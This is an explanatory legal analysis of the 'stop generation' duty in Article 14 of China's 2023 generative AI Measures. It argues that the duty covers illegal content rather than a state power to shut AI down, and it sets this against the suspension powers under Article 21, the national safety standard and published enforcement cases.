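# The "stop generation" duty in China's 2023 generative AI rules, and the claim that it lets the state shut AI down

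## What the Measures are and what Article 14 says

Article 14 of China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Measures) requires companies that run AI services to "stop generation" of illegal content when they find it. The claim that Article 14 lets the Chinese state switch off AI services or models (the shutdown claim) is false. Chinese authorities can order a company to suspend a service, but that power comes from Article 21.

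Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, as ChatGPT does. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for such services on 11 April 2023 and asked for comments. The CAC released the draft alone, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, but six other government bodies signed the final text with it. The Library of Congress' *China* lists them as the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the National Radio and Television Administration, and the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security.

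The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted the Measures at an internal meeting on 23 May 2023, according to the preamble in its *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), an English rendering of the official web page. The order is dated 10 July. The CAC published it on its website on 13 July, as Xinhua's *China moves to support generative AI, regulate applications* (2023) reported the same day. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

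The Measures have a modest legal rank. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023, English text from China Daily), laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee come first, followed by administrative regulations issued by the State Council (the cabinet), and then rules issued by individual ministries and agencies. Departments with overlapping responsibilities may issue such rules jointly, as they did with the Measures. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, describes the Measures as the first departmental rules in China on the supply and use of generative AI.

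The Measures' rank matters because Article 91 of the Legislation Law bars a department from using a rule to add to people's obligations, or to its own powers, without grounds in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. The seven agencies that issued the Measures therefore could not lawfully create a general power to switch off AI systems without such grounds. The Measures cite four statutes as their basis, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. The limit on departmental rules is formal, and enforcing it falls largely to the government itself, since the Legislation Law lets the State Council alter or annul inappropriate ones.

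The Measures are called "interim" but have been in force for more than three years. The CAC (国家网信办 for short in Chinese) still applies them, as shown by its notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, a registration procedure for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Another 955 applications or functions, which call on a model that someone else has already filed, had registered with local offices. Article 14 applies whether or not a service has filed, so it covers more services than these counts include.

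### Which services and companies the Measures cover

Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Article 14 therefore does not apply to a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in-house, or to a bank whose chatbot answers only its own staff. By the same wording, it does not apply to a Chinese company that sells its service only abroad. If the state has special rules for news publishing, film and television, or artistic creation, those rules take precedence.

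The April draft was broader. Its Article 2 covered the "research and development" (研发) of generative AI products, as well as their use, to provide services to the public in China, as shown in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a comparison of the two texts by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (汉坤律师事务所). The final version dropped the reference to research and development and added the exemption. In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), three of the firm's lawyers, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), judged that this greatly reduced the compliance burden of developing models. They thought it would also reassure the many businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently.

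So the Measures do not cover a model that is only in training, and Article 14 cannot be a power to halt a training run. The Measures do regulate some of the training work of companies that offer a public service, but only because those companies are providers. Articles 7 and 8 require them to use lawfully sourced data and base models, improve the quality of their training data, and give clear instructions to the people who label it.

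Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to offer generative AI services, including through a programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another company's model. A firm that builds a public writing app on someone else's model is therefore a provider even if it trained nothing, and the firm that sells access to the model can be one too. A user is an organisation or individual that uses such a service to generate content. The article does not define "the public", so it is somewhat unclear how the exemption applies to companies whose only customers are other businesses.

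### What counts as illegal content

The key term in Article 14 is "illegal content" (违法内容), which the Measures do not define. The nearest thing to a definition is the first item of Article 4, which lists what nobody may generate with these services: incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system; content that endangers national security and interests or damages the national image; incitement to separatism and the undermining of national unity and social stability; promotion of terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred and ethnic discrimination; violence and obscenity; and "false and harmful information" (虚假有害信息).

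The item ends by describing all this as content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, and the word 等 ("and the like") leaves the list open. What counts as illegal therefore depends on other legislation and changes with it. Later items of Article 4 protect intellectual property, reputation, privacy and personal information. Output that infringes these rights is probably illegal too, because other statutes protect them, but the Measures do not settle this.

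Most legal systems restrict terrorist propaganda and some kinds of obscenity, but other entries in Article 4's list are political and very broad. The Measures don't define what damages the national image, and an accurate account of a protest could be treated as a threat to "social stability". The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is a related draft national standard. Its American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write in a note that it is mainly about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Their examples range from pornography, bullying and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. This description is the translators' own, but it fits the order of Article 4, which lists subversion first and obscenity near the end.

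The prohibitions may also become more specific. In July 2026 the CAC sought a second round of comments on a draft revision of China's general rules on internet information services (国家网信办, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知*, 2026). Article 24 of the draft would forbid, among many other things, inciting illegal assemblies and demonstrations, denying the deeds of "heroes and martyrs", and insulting the honour of soldiers.

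A company that follows Article 14 may therefore be suppressing political speech as well as pornography or fraud. Calling the article a censorship rule is well grounded in the text, but censoring a service's output is different from having the power to turn the service off.

### The wording of Article 14

The article has two paragraphs, one on content and one on users who break the law. The first is a single sentence in Chinese. Its key words, from the official text in 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), are these:

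| Chinese | Literal English | Function in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 提供者 | provider | who must act |
| 发现 | discovers | what sets off the duty |
| 违法内容 | illegal content | what the provider acts on |
| 停止生成 | stop generation | first measure |
| 停止传输 | stop transmission | second measure |
| 消除 | eliminate, remove | third measure |
| 模型优化训练 | model optimisation training | the example given of a correction |
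| 有关主管部门 | relevant departments in charge | who receives the report |

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly take measures such as stopping its generation, stopping its transmission and removing it. The provider must then correct the problem, for instance by further training the model, and report to the relevant departments. The duty begins when the provider discovers the content, without any order from an official, and the authorities are involved only at the end, when they receive the report.

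The phrase "stop generation" has no object, in Chinese or in the usual English versions, so on its own it could reasonably be read to mean that the whole model has to stop. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which reproduces the translation by the website China Law Translate, has "stopping generation, stopping transmission, and removal". In Article 14, these three measures apply when illegal content is discovered, and they are ways of disposing of that content. "Removal" fits a text or a picture, but would be an odd word for what happens to a service. Article 13 supports this reading, since it requires providers to keep their services safe, stable and continuous so that people can use them normally. Article 14 doesn't require a provider to take a whole function offline while it fixes a fault, though it doesn't forbid this either.

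The term "relevant departments" is vaguer, since Article 14 names no agency. The article also sets no deadline in hours or days. Article 16 lists the bodies with responsibilities for generative AI, including the internet, police, education, broadcasting and publishing authorities, so which one should receive a report presumably depends on the content and the kind of service.

The CAC also presented the duty as a service norm when the Measures came out. The official questions and answers, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, include it in the reply on those norms, beside the labelling of generated images and the protection of minors from over-reliance. Article 14 is likewise in Chapter III of the Measures, on service norms, while the chapter on supervision and legal liability begins at Article 16.

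At least one Chinese commentator even saw the article as a relief for companies. In *财经三人谈:新规出台,如何推动生成式人工智能发展向上向善* (李, 姚 and 欧), a set of three short commentaries on the new rules, Li Aijun compared the article to a "safe harbour", a rule that shields a company from liability so long as it stays within set limits. This goes further than the wording, which contains no promise that a provider who takes the listed steps will escape punishment. But Li, too, took the article to be about the position of companies.

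Under the second paragraph, a provider that discovers a user is using the service for illegal activities must act against that user in accordance with the law and their service agreement. It can warn the user (警示), limit functions (限制功能), and suspend or terminate service to the user (暂停或者终止向其提供服务). It must also keep records, which the first paragraph does not mention, and report to the relevant departments.

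Articles 14 and 21 both use the Chinese verb 暂停 ("suspend"), so the two kinds of suspension are easy to confuse. Under Article 14 a company suspends one customer's access to the service, whereas under Article 21 an authority orders the company to suspend the service itself.

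## What a provider must do when it finds illegal content

Article 14 lists six steps in order: the provider discovers illegal content, stops generating it, stops transmitting it, removes it, corrects the fault and reports to the authorities. A chatbot's model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and the service usually sends each piece to the user's screen immediately. The start of an illegal answer may therefore already be on the screen and in the user's chat history while the model is still writing the rest.

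### Discovery

The Measures do not define "discovers" (发现). An employee who reads a prohibited answer has plainly discovered it. An employee who reads a user's complaint about one probably has too, since Article 15 requires providers to run a complaints channel and act on the complaints they receive. It is less clear whether a provider discovers content when an automatic filter blocks an answer that no employee sees. If it does, the Measures, read literally, would require a large service to report every blocked answer to the authorities, since they set no minimum threshold for reporting.

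Article 14 also doesn't make clear whether a provider has to search for illegal content. Older internet law uses the same verb for finding such content, and Chinese writers on that law generally expect companies to search. In *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, a commentary on the amended Cybersecurity Law, Fang Yu (方禹) describes platforms finding illegal content through their own patrols (巡查), with regulators stepping in to correct what the platforms miss.

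Wang Ding's (王玎) 2024 article on network operators' duty to review illegal information, *论网络运营者的违法信息审查义务*, argues that an operator who fails to spot illegal information is not automatically liable. In Wang's view, liability depends mainly on procedure, meaning whether the operator supervised and trained its AI model, controlled the quality of its data, employed human reviewers and set up the relevant systems. On that view, a provider could not escape Article 14 by refusing to look for illegal content, but it would have a defence if it looked properly and still missed something. The Measures themselves contain no such rule.

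Article 9 of the Measures also makes a chatbot company responsible as a "producer of online information content" (网络信息内容生产者). The company therefore cannot blame users for its model's output as easily as a website can blame users for what they post.

### Stopping, withholding and removing

For a chatbot, stopping generation means that the model no longer produces the content. The service can cut an answer off in mid-sentence, or refuse a prompt that has led to the same text before. Stopping transmission means that the provider's server no longer sends existing text to the user's screen, or to other companies' apps that use the model through an API. Removal means deleting the remaining copies, for example from a chat history or a public page where users share their results. Article 14 does not address copies outside the provider's control, such as a screenshot on somebody's phone.

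The provider must act "promptly" (及时). The older laws on websites use "immediately" (立即), which is stricter. How quickly the provider must act presumably depends on the danger, so a false evacuation order would call for a faster response than a defamatory sentence in a private chat. Article 15 requires providers to publish time limits for responding to complaints but lets them choose the limits.

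The word 等 ("such as") follows the three measures, so a provider may also use others, such as blocking certain keywords or disabling the feature that produced the content. The word also leaves some doubt about whether all three measures are compulsory every time. They can hardly be, because if a filter stops an answer before any of it reaches the user, the provider has nothing to remove from the screen.

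### Correction and report

Stopping one answer does not change the model, which may produce the same text in reply to a slightly different question. Article 14 therefore also requires the provider to rectify the problem (整改), and gives further training as the example. This training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it less likely to produce the content, though it rarely rules out a repeat.

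Another 等 follows this example, so the provider may choose a different correction. It could update its filter or rewrite the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. This flexibility matters to a company that builds its app on another firm's model, because it may be unable to retrain that model. It is still unclear whether a better filter alone is enough when the underlying model still tends to write the prohibited text.

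Article 14 does not specify the form or contents of the report to the authorities, and it does not require the provider to wait for a reply or get permission before continuing.

### What comes from older internet law

Most of this sequence already appeared in the State Council's 2000 rules on internet information services. Article 16, in the original numbering, requires a website operator that discovers content "clearly" within a list of banned categories to immediately stop transmitting it, keep records and report it, according to China Daily's *Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures* (2019). The State Council has since revised the rules, effective 20 January 2025, according to Han Kun's list of new legislation for December 2024.

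Point 5 of a 2012 decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress added removal to the standard wording. The operator must stop transmission (停止传输) and take "measures such as removal" (消除等处置措施), according to the Chinese text in DigiChina's *National People's Congress Standing Committee Decision Concerning Strengthening Network Information Protection* (2012). Article 14 of the Measures uses the same words.

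The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 repeated the formula and added a duty to prevent the information from spreading. Commentary from before 2026 cites the duty on illegal information as Article 47, but it is now Article 49 in the English translation by CSET, the Georgetown centre. The law's first amendment, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the Library of Congress, raised the article numbers in this chapter by two. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* shows the old Article 40 becoming Article 42.

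| Text | Provision | Speed | Measures against the content | Further duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet information rules, 2000 | Article 16 (original numbering) | immediately | stop transmission | keep records, report |
| Legislature's decision, 2012 | Point 5 | immediately | stop transmission, remove | keep records, report |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 2026 | Article 49 | immediately | stop transmission, remove, prevent spread | keep records, report |
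| The Measures, 2023 | Article 14, first paragraph | promptly | stop generation, stop transmission, remove | correct the model, report |

The AI rules add the duties to "stop generation" and to correct the model. The older laws deal mainly with information that users publish, which an operator can take down. A chatbot's provider runs the system that writes the text, and deleting one copy of the text doesn't fix that system.

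### How the drafters arrived at Article 14

The April draft put these duties in separate articles. Article 13 of AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) was mainly about complaints. If a provider discovered or learned that generated material infringed someone's likeness, reputation, privacy or trade secrets, or did not meet the draft's requirements, it had to take measures to stop generation and prevent the harm from continuing.

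Under draft Article 15, if a provider found non-compliant content or users reported it, the provider had to filter the content and, within three months, use further training or similar methods to prevent the model from generating it again. Draft Article 19 required providers to suspend or terminate service to users who broke the law or violated business ethics or social morality. Its examples included spam, malicious software and online hype.

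The final text combined the three duties in Article 14 and dropped the three-month deadline. In a side-by-side comparison, Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun labelled the article "adjusted and merged". Cai also judged that the final Measures impose more restrained duties than the draft, which is true of what triggers the duty. The draft covered any content that fell short of the Measures, and its Article 4 required generated content to be "true and accurate", so a wrong date in a history answer could have triggered the duty. The final Article 14 applies only to illegal content.

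In other respects the final version is stricter. Both paragraphs of Article 14 require providers to report to the authorities, while the draft articles on stopping generation, retraining and abusive users did not. Providers no longer have to finish retraining within three months, which may be too short for a fault that is hard to fix, but they also can no longer claim that the rules give them three months.

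*Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023) wrongly states that the final Measures deleted the draft's requirement to stop generating illegal content. The phrase 停止生成 ("stop generation") is in the final Article 14. It was removed from the article on complaints, which may explain the mistake. The paper correctly states that the final text dropped the three-month limit, but it places that limit in Article 13 of the draft instead of Article 15.

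### Whether "stop generation" means switching off the service

One argument for a wider reading is that "stop generation" has no object. Generating content is all such a service does, so the phrase could cover the whole service. Another, practical argument is that one model produces all of a chatbot's answers, and a company that cannot isolate a fault may have no quick remedy except to take all or part of the chatbot offline.

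Article 14 does not state the object of "stop generation", but the natural reading is that the provider must stop generating the illegal content. Older laws with similar wording state the object. The 2012 decision requires the operator to stop transmitting "that information" (停止传输该信息), and Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law likewise refers to the transmission of "such information". Article 14 shortens this formula and adds "stop generation" before it. At least one English version, from CYRILLA, includes the object in the phrase "stopping its generation or transmission".

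Under the 2000 rules, the duty to stop transmission cannot have meant closing the website, because closure is a penalty for serious failures to stop transmission. It would be pointless as a penalty if the duty already required it. Article 14 places "stop generation" beside the same phrase, "stop transmission", so it would be odd if "stop generation" required so much more.

Chinese law also has ordinary wording for ending a service. Under Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, companies that transmit electronic information or distribute apps must "stop providing services" to users who they know are spreading malicious programs or prohibited information. The drafters of the Measures used similar wording in the second paragraph of Article 14, a few lines after "stop generation", for individual users who break the law.

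Reading "stop generation" as a duty to shut down the whole service would also produce a strange result. A provider could respond to a user's deliberate lawbreaking by warning that user, but would have to cut off every user if the model produced one illegal paragraph. Article 13's duty to provide continuous service supports the narrower reading too, but it would prove little on its own, since a specific duty to stop could override a general duty.

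The wording of the duty and its history make it hard to read as letting the state shut AI down, although a provider may choose to go offline if it has no other way to stop the content.

### An invented example

During the January 2025 earthquake in Shigatse, Tibet, a widely circulated image of a child trapped under rubble turned out to be AI-generated, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The following case is invented but involves similar content.

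Suppose a user asks a public chatbot for a news bulletin about a dam collapse in a real Chinese city where no dam has collapsed. The model starts to write one, with a death toll and a made-up quotation from a rescue official. After two sentences, the provider's filter flags the text, and an employee confirms that it is false and could cause panic. If the bulletin counts as "false and harmful information" under Article 4, the provider has now discovered illegal content. A passage in a novel about the same disaster might well not count.

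The filter has already halted the answer, so the model never writes the third sentence. The provider's server sends nothing more to the user's screen and disables the link for sharing the conversation. The provider then deletes the two sentences from the chat history. It also searches its records for similar bulletins and deletes the one it finds in another account.

That afternoon its engineers add the pattern to the filter. Over the following weeks they train the model to refuse to present invented disasters as news. The provider also reports the incident to the authorities. Meanwhile, everyone else keeps using the chatbot for homework, recipes and computer code.

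The second paragraph of Article 14 governs what happens to the user. If the user was only curious, the provider may have no illegal activity to act on. If the user was producing fake bulletins to spread online, the provider must act against the account, keep records and report the matter. In *AI in Chains*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qi argued that this reporting duty could put people off Chinese chatbots, because a user might fear generating harmful material by accident. The fear is understandable because the banned categories are broad, but the provider must report a user only if it discovers them engaging in illegal activities.

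If a faulty update had instead led the model to write fake bulletins for thousands of people at once, the provider might sensibly withdraw the update or pause the chatbot for an hour. The provider would be deciding for itself how to stop the content.

### What the national standard adds

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adds some of the detail that Article 14 lacks. It is the final version of the draft standard on basic safety requirements and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies as a law does. But its introduction, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), says that it supports the filing procedure, as well as testing and evaluation. A company that wants to complete its filing therefore has good reason to meet the standard.

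The standard lists 31 safety risks. The first eight closely follow the political and criminal categories in Article 4 of the Measures, and the rest include discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of personal rights and, for sensitive uses such as medical information, inaccurate answers. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31. It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions that the model should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. The Chinese text of the standard sets these thresholds:

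| What the test measures | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions with human checking, 1,000 with automatic checking | at least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% |

The 90% threshold is in the body of the standard, while the two refusal thresholds appear only in an annex of reference methods. The limit on unnecessary refusals discourages providers from blocking every sensitive subject as a precaution, because the questions a general chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

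The 90% figure applies to the model's unfiltered output. A model can therefore pass even if up to one in ten of its answers to the test questions contains one of the listed risks. The standard allows for some bad output, which filters and later corrections are meant to deal with. That fits badly with the idea that a single illegal answer obliges a provider to shut down.

Its closest counterpart to Article 14 is a requirement to monitor the service regularly, have emergency measures ready for the model, and deal promptly with safety problems. The provider must then improve the model, for instance through fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards better answers). Here too, "promptly" has no specific time limit. The provider must set its own time limit for complaints.

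The standard requires providers to check what users type, using keywords, classification models (software that sorts text into categories) or other means. Providers must also announce in advance that a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" (不良) information several times in a row, or a certain number of times in one day, will face measures such as suspension of service. Each provider chooses the number. This goes beyond Article 14, which mentions illegal activities but not unhealthy prompts. A user can lose access because of what they typed, even if the model refused every request. Providers must also employ enough people to monitor a service of their size, and keep backups and recovery plans to ensure business continuity.

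It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply these requirements. CSET questions in its introductory note whether the more stringent ones are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

The standard also covers models that run on a user's own phone or computer, where the provider can't cut off an answer from a server. These products must include a safety module that checks the model's output on the device, using keyword lists and similar tools. The provider must update those lists regularly when the device is online.

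## What the Chinese authorities themselves can order

Article 14 sets out providers' duties. Officials' powers are in the next chapter of the Measures, which covers filings, inspections, measures against foreign services, and penalties. In the Measures, only Article 21, on penalties, allows officials to order a provider to suspend its service.

### Filing, inspections and foreign services

Article 17 requires a security assessment, as well as the filing, for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Article 6 of the April draft went further by requiring an assessment by the CAC before any generative AI product reached the public, according to Huang, Toner and colleagues' translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

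The narrower final wording still covers many services. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* reports that 302 had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. The total has since roughly quadrupled. For the services that need it, the filing works much like a licence, though Article 17 doesn't use that word.

Under Article 19, when officials inspect a service, the provider must explain where its training data came from, how the data was labelled and how its algorithms work. It must also give the inspectors technical help and data. The inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. What they learn could justify a penalty, but Article 19 doesn't let them stop the service.

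Article 20, which had no equivalent in the April draft, covers services offered from outside mainland China. If such a service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC tells the relevant bodies to take, in AGORA's text, "technical measures and other necessary measures". The accounting firm PwC China takes this to mean that the CAC can have the service blocked or intercepted (*《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, 2023). Blocking cuts off users in mainland China but leaves the service running elsewhere.

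### How Article 21 works

Under the first part of Article 21, if a provider breaks the Measures, the authorities apply the penalties in the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress, or in other laws and administrative regulations. A company that trained its chatbot on unlawfully collected personal data, for example, could face penalties under the Personal Information Protection Law.

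Article 21's own penalties apply only where those laws have no applicable provision. The authority can then warn the provider, criticise it publicly (通报批评) or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, the authority orders it to suspend the service concerned. In a serious case, the authority therefore doesn't have to give the provider a chance to correct the problem first.

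The Measures do not define "serious". They also set no limit on how long a suspension can last and do not explain how a provider can get one lifted. The scope of an order is also unclear, because "related services" (相关服务) could mean a single function, such as image generation, or a whole chatbot. Article 21 ends by referring breaches of public security rules to the police and crimes to the criminal courts.

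The suspension power may have a weak legal basis. Where higher legislation sets no penalty, China's Administrative Penalty Law lets departmental rules create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A provider could therefore argue that a suspension order needs another legal basis. It is uncertain whether a Chinese court would agree, and the authorities can often avoid the problem by using the separate suspension power in the Cybersecurity Law.

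Article 21 does not assign these orders to any one agency. Sheng, Liu and Yao (2026), researchers at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, found in *Research on the content safety regulation of generative artificial intelligence* that the roles of the police, the internet regulator and the industry ministry are unclear and overlap, which in their view makes enforcement less effective. A provider may therefore have to deal with several authorities.

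### When the example could lead to suspension

In the earlier example of the chatbot that wrote a bulletin about an imaginary dam collapse, the provider stopped the bulletin, removed the copies, retrained the model and reported the incident. After those steps, a regulator would have little reason to order the service suspended.

Suppose instead that the provider has only added that city's name to its filter. The chatbot keeps writing convincing bulletins about dam collapses in other cities, and users complain to the local internet regulator. Inspectors ask how the provider trained and tested the model, and learn that nobody has tried to correct the fault.

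The regulator first checks whether another law provides a penalty, as the Cybersecurity Law may well do. If none does, it warns the provider and gives it, say, 15 days to fix the problem. If the provider misses that deadline, the regulator can order it to suspend the service. The regulator could act sooner if a bulletin had spread widely and caused thousands of people to flee their homes, since it would probably treat that as serious.

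The order might cover only news-style writing, or it might take the whole chatbot offline. Either way, the provider would keep the model, and its staff could still retrain it and use it internally, since the Measures cover only services offered to the public.

### Fines and closures under other laws

The April draft had a harsher version of the same article. Under its Article 20, a provider that refused to correct a problem, or whose violation was serious, faced suspension or termination of its service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The final text dropped the fine and the power to terminate. PwC China took this to mean that regulators prefer to guide companies towards compliance before punishing them.

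However, the change mattered only where other legislation set no penalty. The draft also applied existing laws first, and the fines and closures in those laws never depended on the Measures. For instance, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. It also lets authorities order an app that handles personal data illegally to suspend or end its service.

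The Cybersecurity Law is more relevant to illegal content, and its penalties have risen. China's legislature approved the amended law on 28 October 2025, amid alarm over AI-generated images of earthquake damage and a faked kidnapping, according to Agarwal, in *China tightens control on AI-generated content*. Since 1 January 2026, a company that fails to stop and remove prohibited information has faced these penalties:

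| Situation | Fine for the company | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (optional) | correction order, warning, public criticism |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | possible suspension of business, closure of the website or app, or loss of licences |
| Especially serious effects | 2 million to 10 million yuan | suspension, closure or loss of licences |

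Authorities can fine the responsible managers separately. Before the amendment, they could fine the company at most 500,000 yuan, although they could already suspend its business or close its website. The current maximum fine is 100 times the highest fine in the April draft.

The duty behind these penalties applies more naturally to users' posts than to a model's own output, but regulators have also used the Cybersecurity Law against a chatbot, in a Chongqing case described below.

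### Content, services and models

The shutdown claim often treats a piece of content, a public service and a model as if they were the same thing. Chinese law gives the authorities different powers over each:

| Object | The provider's own duty under the Measures | What authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| A piece of content | stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it (Article 14) | order its removal under the Cybersecurity Law |
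| A public service | keep it safe and stable (Article 13) | order corrections or suspension (Article 21), close it under other laws, or have a foreign service blocked (Article 20) |
| A model or its training | use lawful data (Article 7) and correct the model after finding illegal content (Article 14) | demand explanations (Article 19) and order corrections (Article 21) |

The authorities can order the removal of a particular text without taking action against the service that produced it. The Cybersecurity Law lets them require a network operator to stop transmitting prohibited information, remove it and keep records.

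A suspension order under Article 21 covers a service, so it can stop the public from using a model without affecting the model itself. If the company has released the model for anyone to download, the order would not delete the copies on other people's computers or directly affect other companies' services that use those copies.

The authorities have some influence over how companies build models. A correction order could require a provider to replace unlawful training data or retrain a model that keeps producing prohibited text. During a 2026 campaign, Zhejiang province's internet regulator examined companies' training data and their models' ability to screen content, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The regulator then organised improvements that included frequent repeat testing. Nationwide, the campaign also led to the removal of nine open-source datasets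 that broke the rules.

This gives the authorities control over development, but not a general power to halt training or delete a model. Other laws may still apply to a laboratory that falls outside the Measures, for example if it uses stolen personal data.

The Cybersecurity Law also gives the Chinese state a much broader emergency power. With the State Council's approval, authorities can temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident. This could cut people off from an AI service along with everything else online, but the power is separate from Article 14.

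### Published enforcement cases

Some of the clearest orders to stop a service have concerned unauthorised access to ChatGPT. In 2024, Chongqing's internet regulator named a studio in Nanchuan district that ran more than ten websites and had offered ChatGPT without a safety assessment. Officials summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately because the assessment was missing (Feng, *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*).

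Later that month, MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024) reported that regulators in the city had penalised four AI providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law. Three had offered services illegally, and the fourth had spread illegal content. The penalties may have included suspending an AI writing site's generation function, but this is unconfirmed. If they did, officials used a suspension power against a public service.

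A December 2025 case from Chongqing's Rongchang district is closer to the situation Article 14 describes. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that an AI platform's chat function had generated prohibited material and that its operator had not set up the required security and content-moderation systems. The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Measures, ordered the operator to fix the problems by a deadline, and formally warned the responsible staff. MLex mentions no suspension.

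Large companies' products have received similar treatment. In April 2026, the CAC announced penalties for the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, which had failed to label AI-generated content properly. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Measures and the separate labelling rules as the legal basis. According to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), the apps faced regulatory inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and the individuals responsible were penalized.

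The CAC also runs national campaigns against the misuse of AI. These campaigns involve far more removals than individual penalty notices suggest:

| Period | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Products or sites dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | over 960,000 | nearly 3,700 | over 3,500 AI products |
| First phase of the 2026 campaign, from April | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 14,000 AI products |
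| Campaign update, 2 September 2026 | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 websites and apps |

The 2025 figures come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), and the September 2026 figures from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The September totals are lower than the first-phase totals in two columns, so they probably cover only the second phase.

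An "AI product" in these counts can be anything from an app to a small custom chatbot on somebody else's platform. In Shanghai, for instance, the 2025 campaign took down about 2,700 "agents" that broke the rules, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The campaign's targets there included unregistered AI services, tools for undressing people in photographs, and unauthorised copies of faces and voices. The authorities do get AI products taken offline, sometimes in large numbers, but the totals do not show how many cases involved a formal suspension order or how many products later returned.

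### Can officials stop a service without a formal order?

A defender of the shutdown claim could reply that the wording of the Measures matters less than the power officials have over companies. A company that needs to complete a filing has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the regulator. Officials can summon its managers for a talk (约谈), and a company that expects trouble may withdraw a product before anyone issues an order. The public would then not know whether the state had asked for the shutdown. Some observers might suspect that this happened with ChatYuan, a Chinese chatbot that went offline in February 2023, before the Measures existed.

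App stores give officials another way to apply pressure. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解石坡 and 赵攀, 2023), an analysis for Han Kun, quotes the store's explanation that the apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China. The store, not a government agency, removed the apps, but the developers still lost their main route to customers. In 2026, Huawei added a special check of AI filings and labels to its app store, Xinhua reported.

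These cases partly support the argument, since filing rules and pressure on app stores can keep a service from the public without a suspension order, and the Nanchuan studio had to disable ChatGPT immediately. But in both ChatGPT cases the stated problem was missing approval. Neither the studio nor the apps went offline because a provider found illegal content and had to "stop generation", so officials would have the same leverage without Article 14.

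Regulators also used milder measures in the cases about illegal output and labelling. In Rongchang, a chatbot had produced prohibited material, and regulators reportedly responded with a deadline and a warning. This evidence is limited, since regulators choose which cases to publish and informal pressure leaves few records, but it suggests that they do not treat every illegal answer as a reason to shut down a service.

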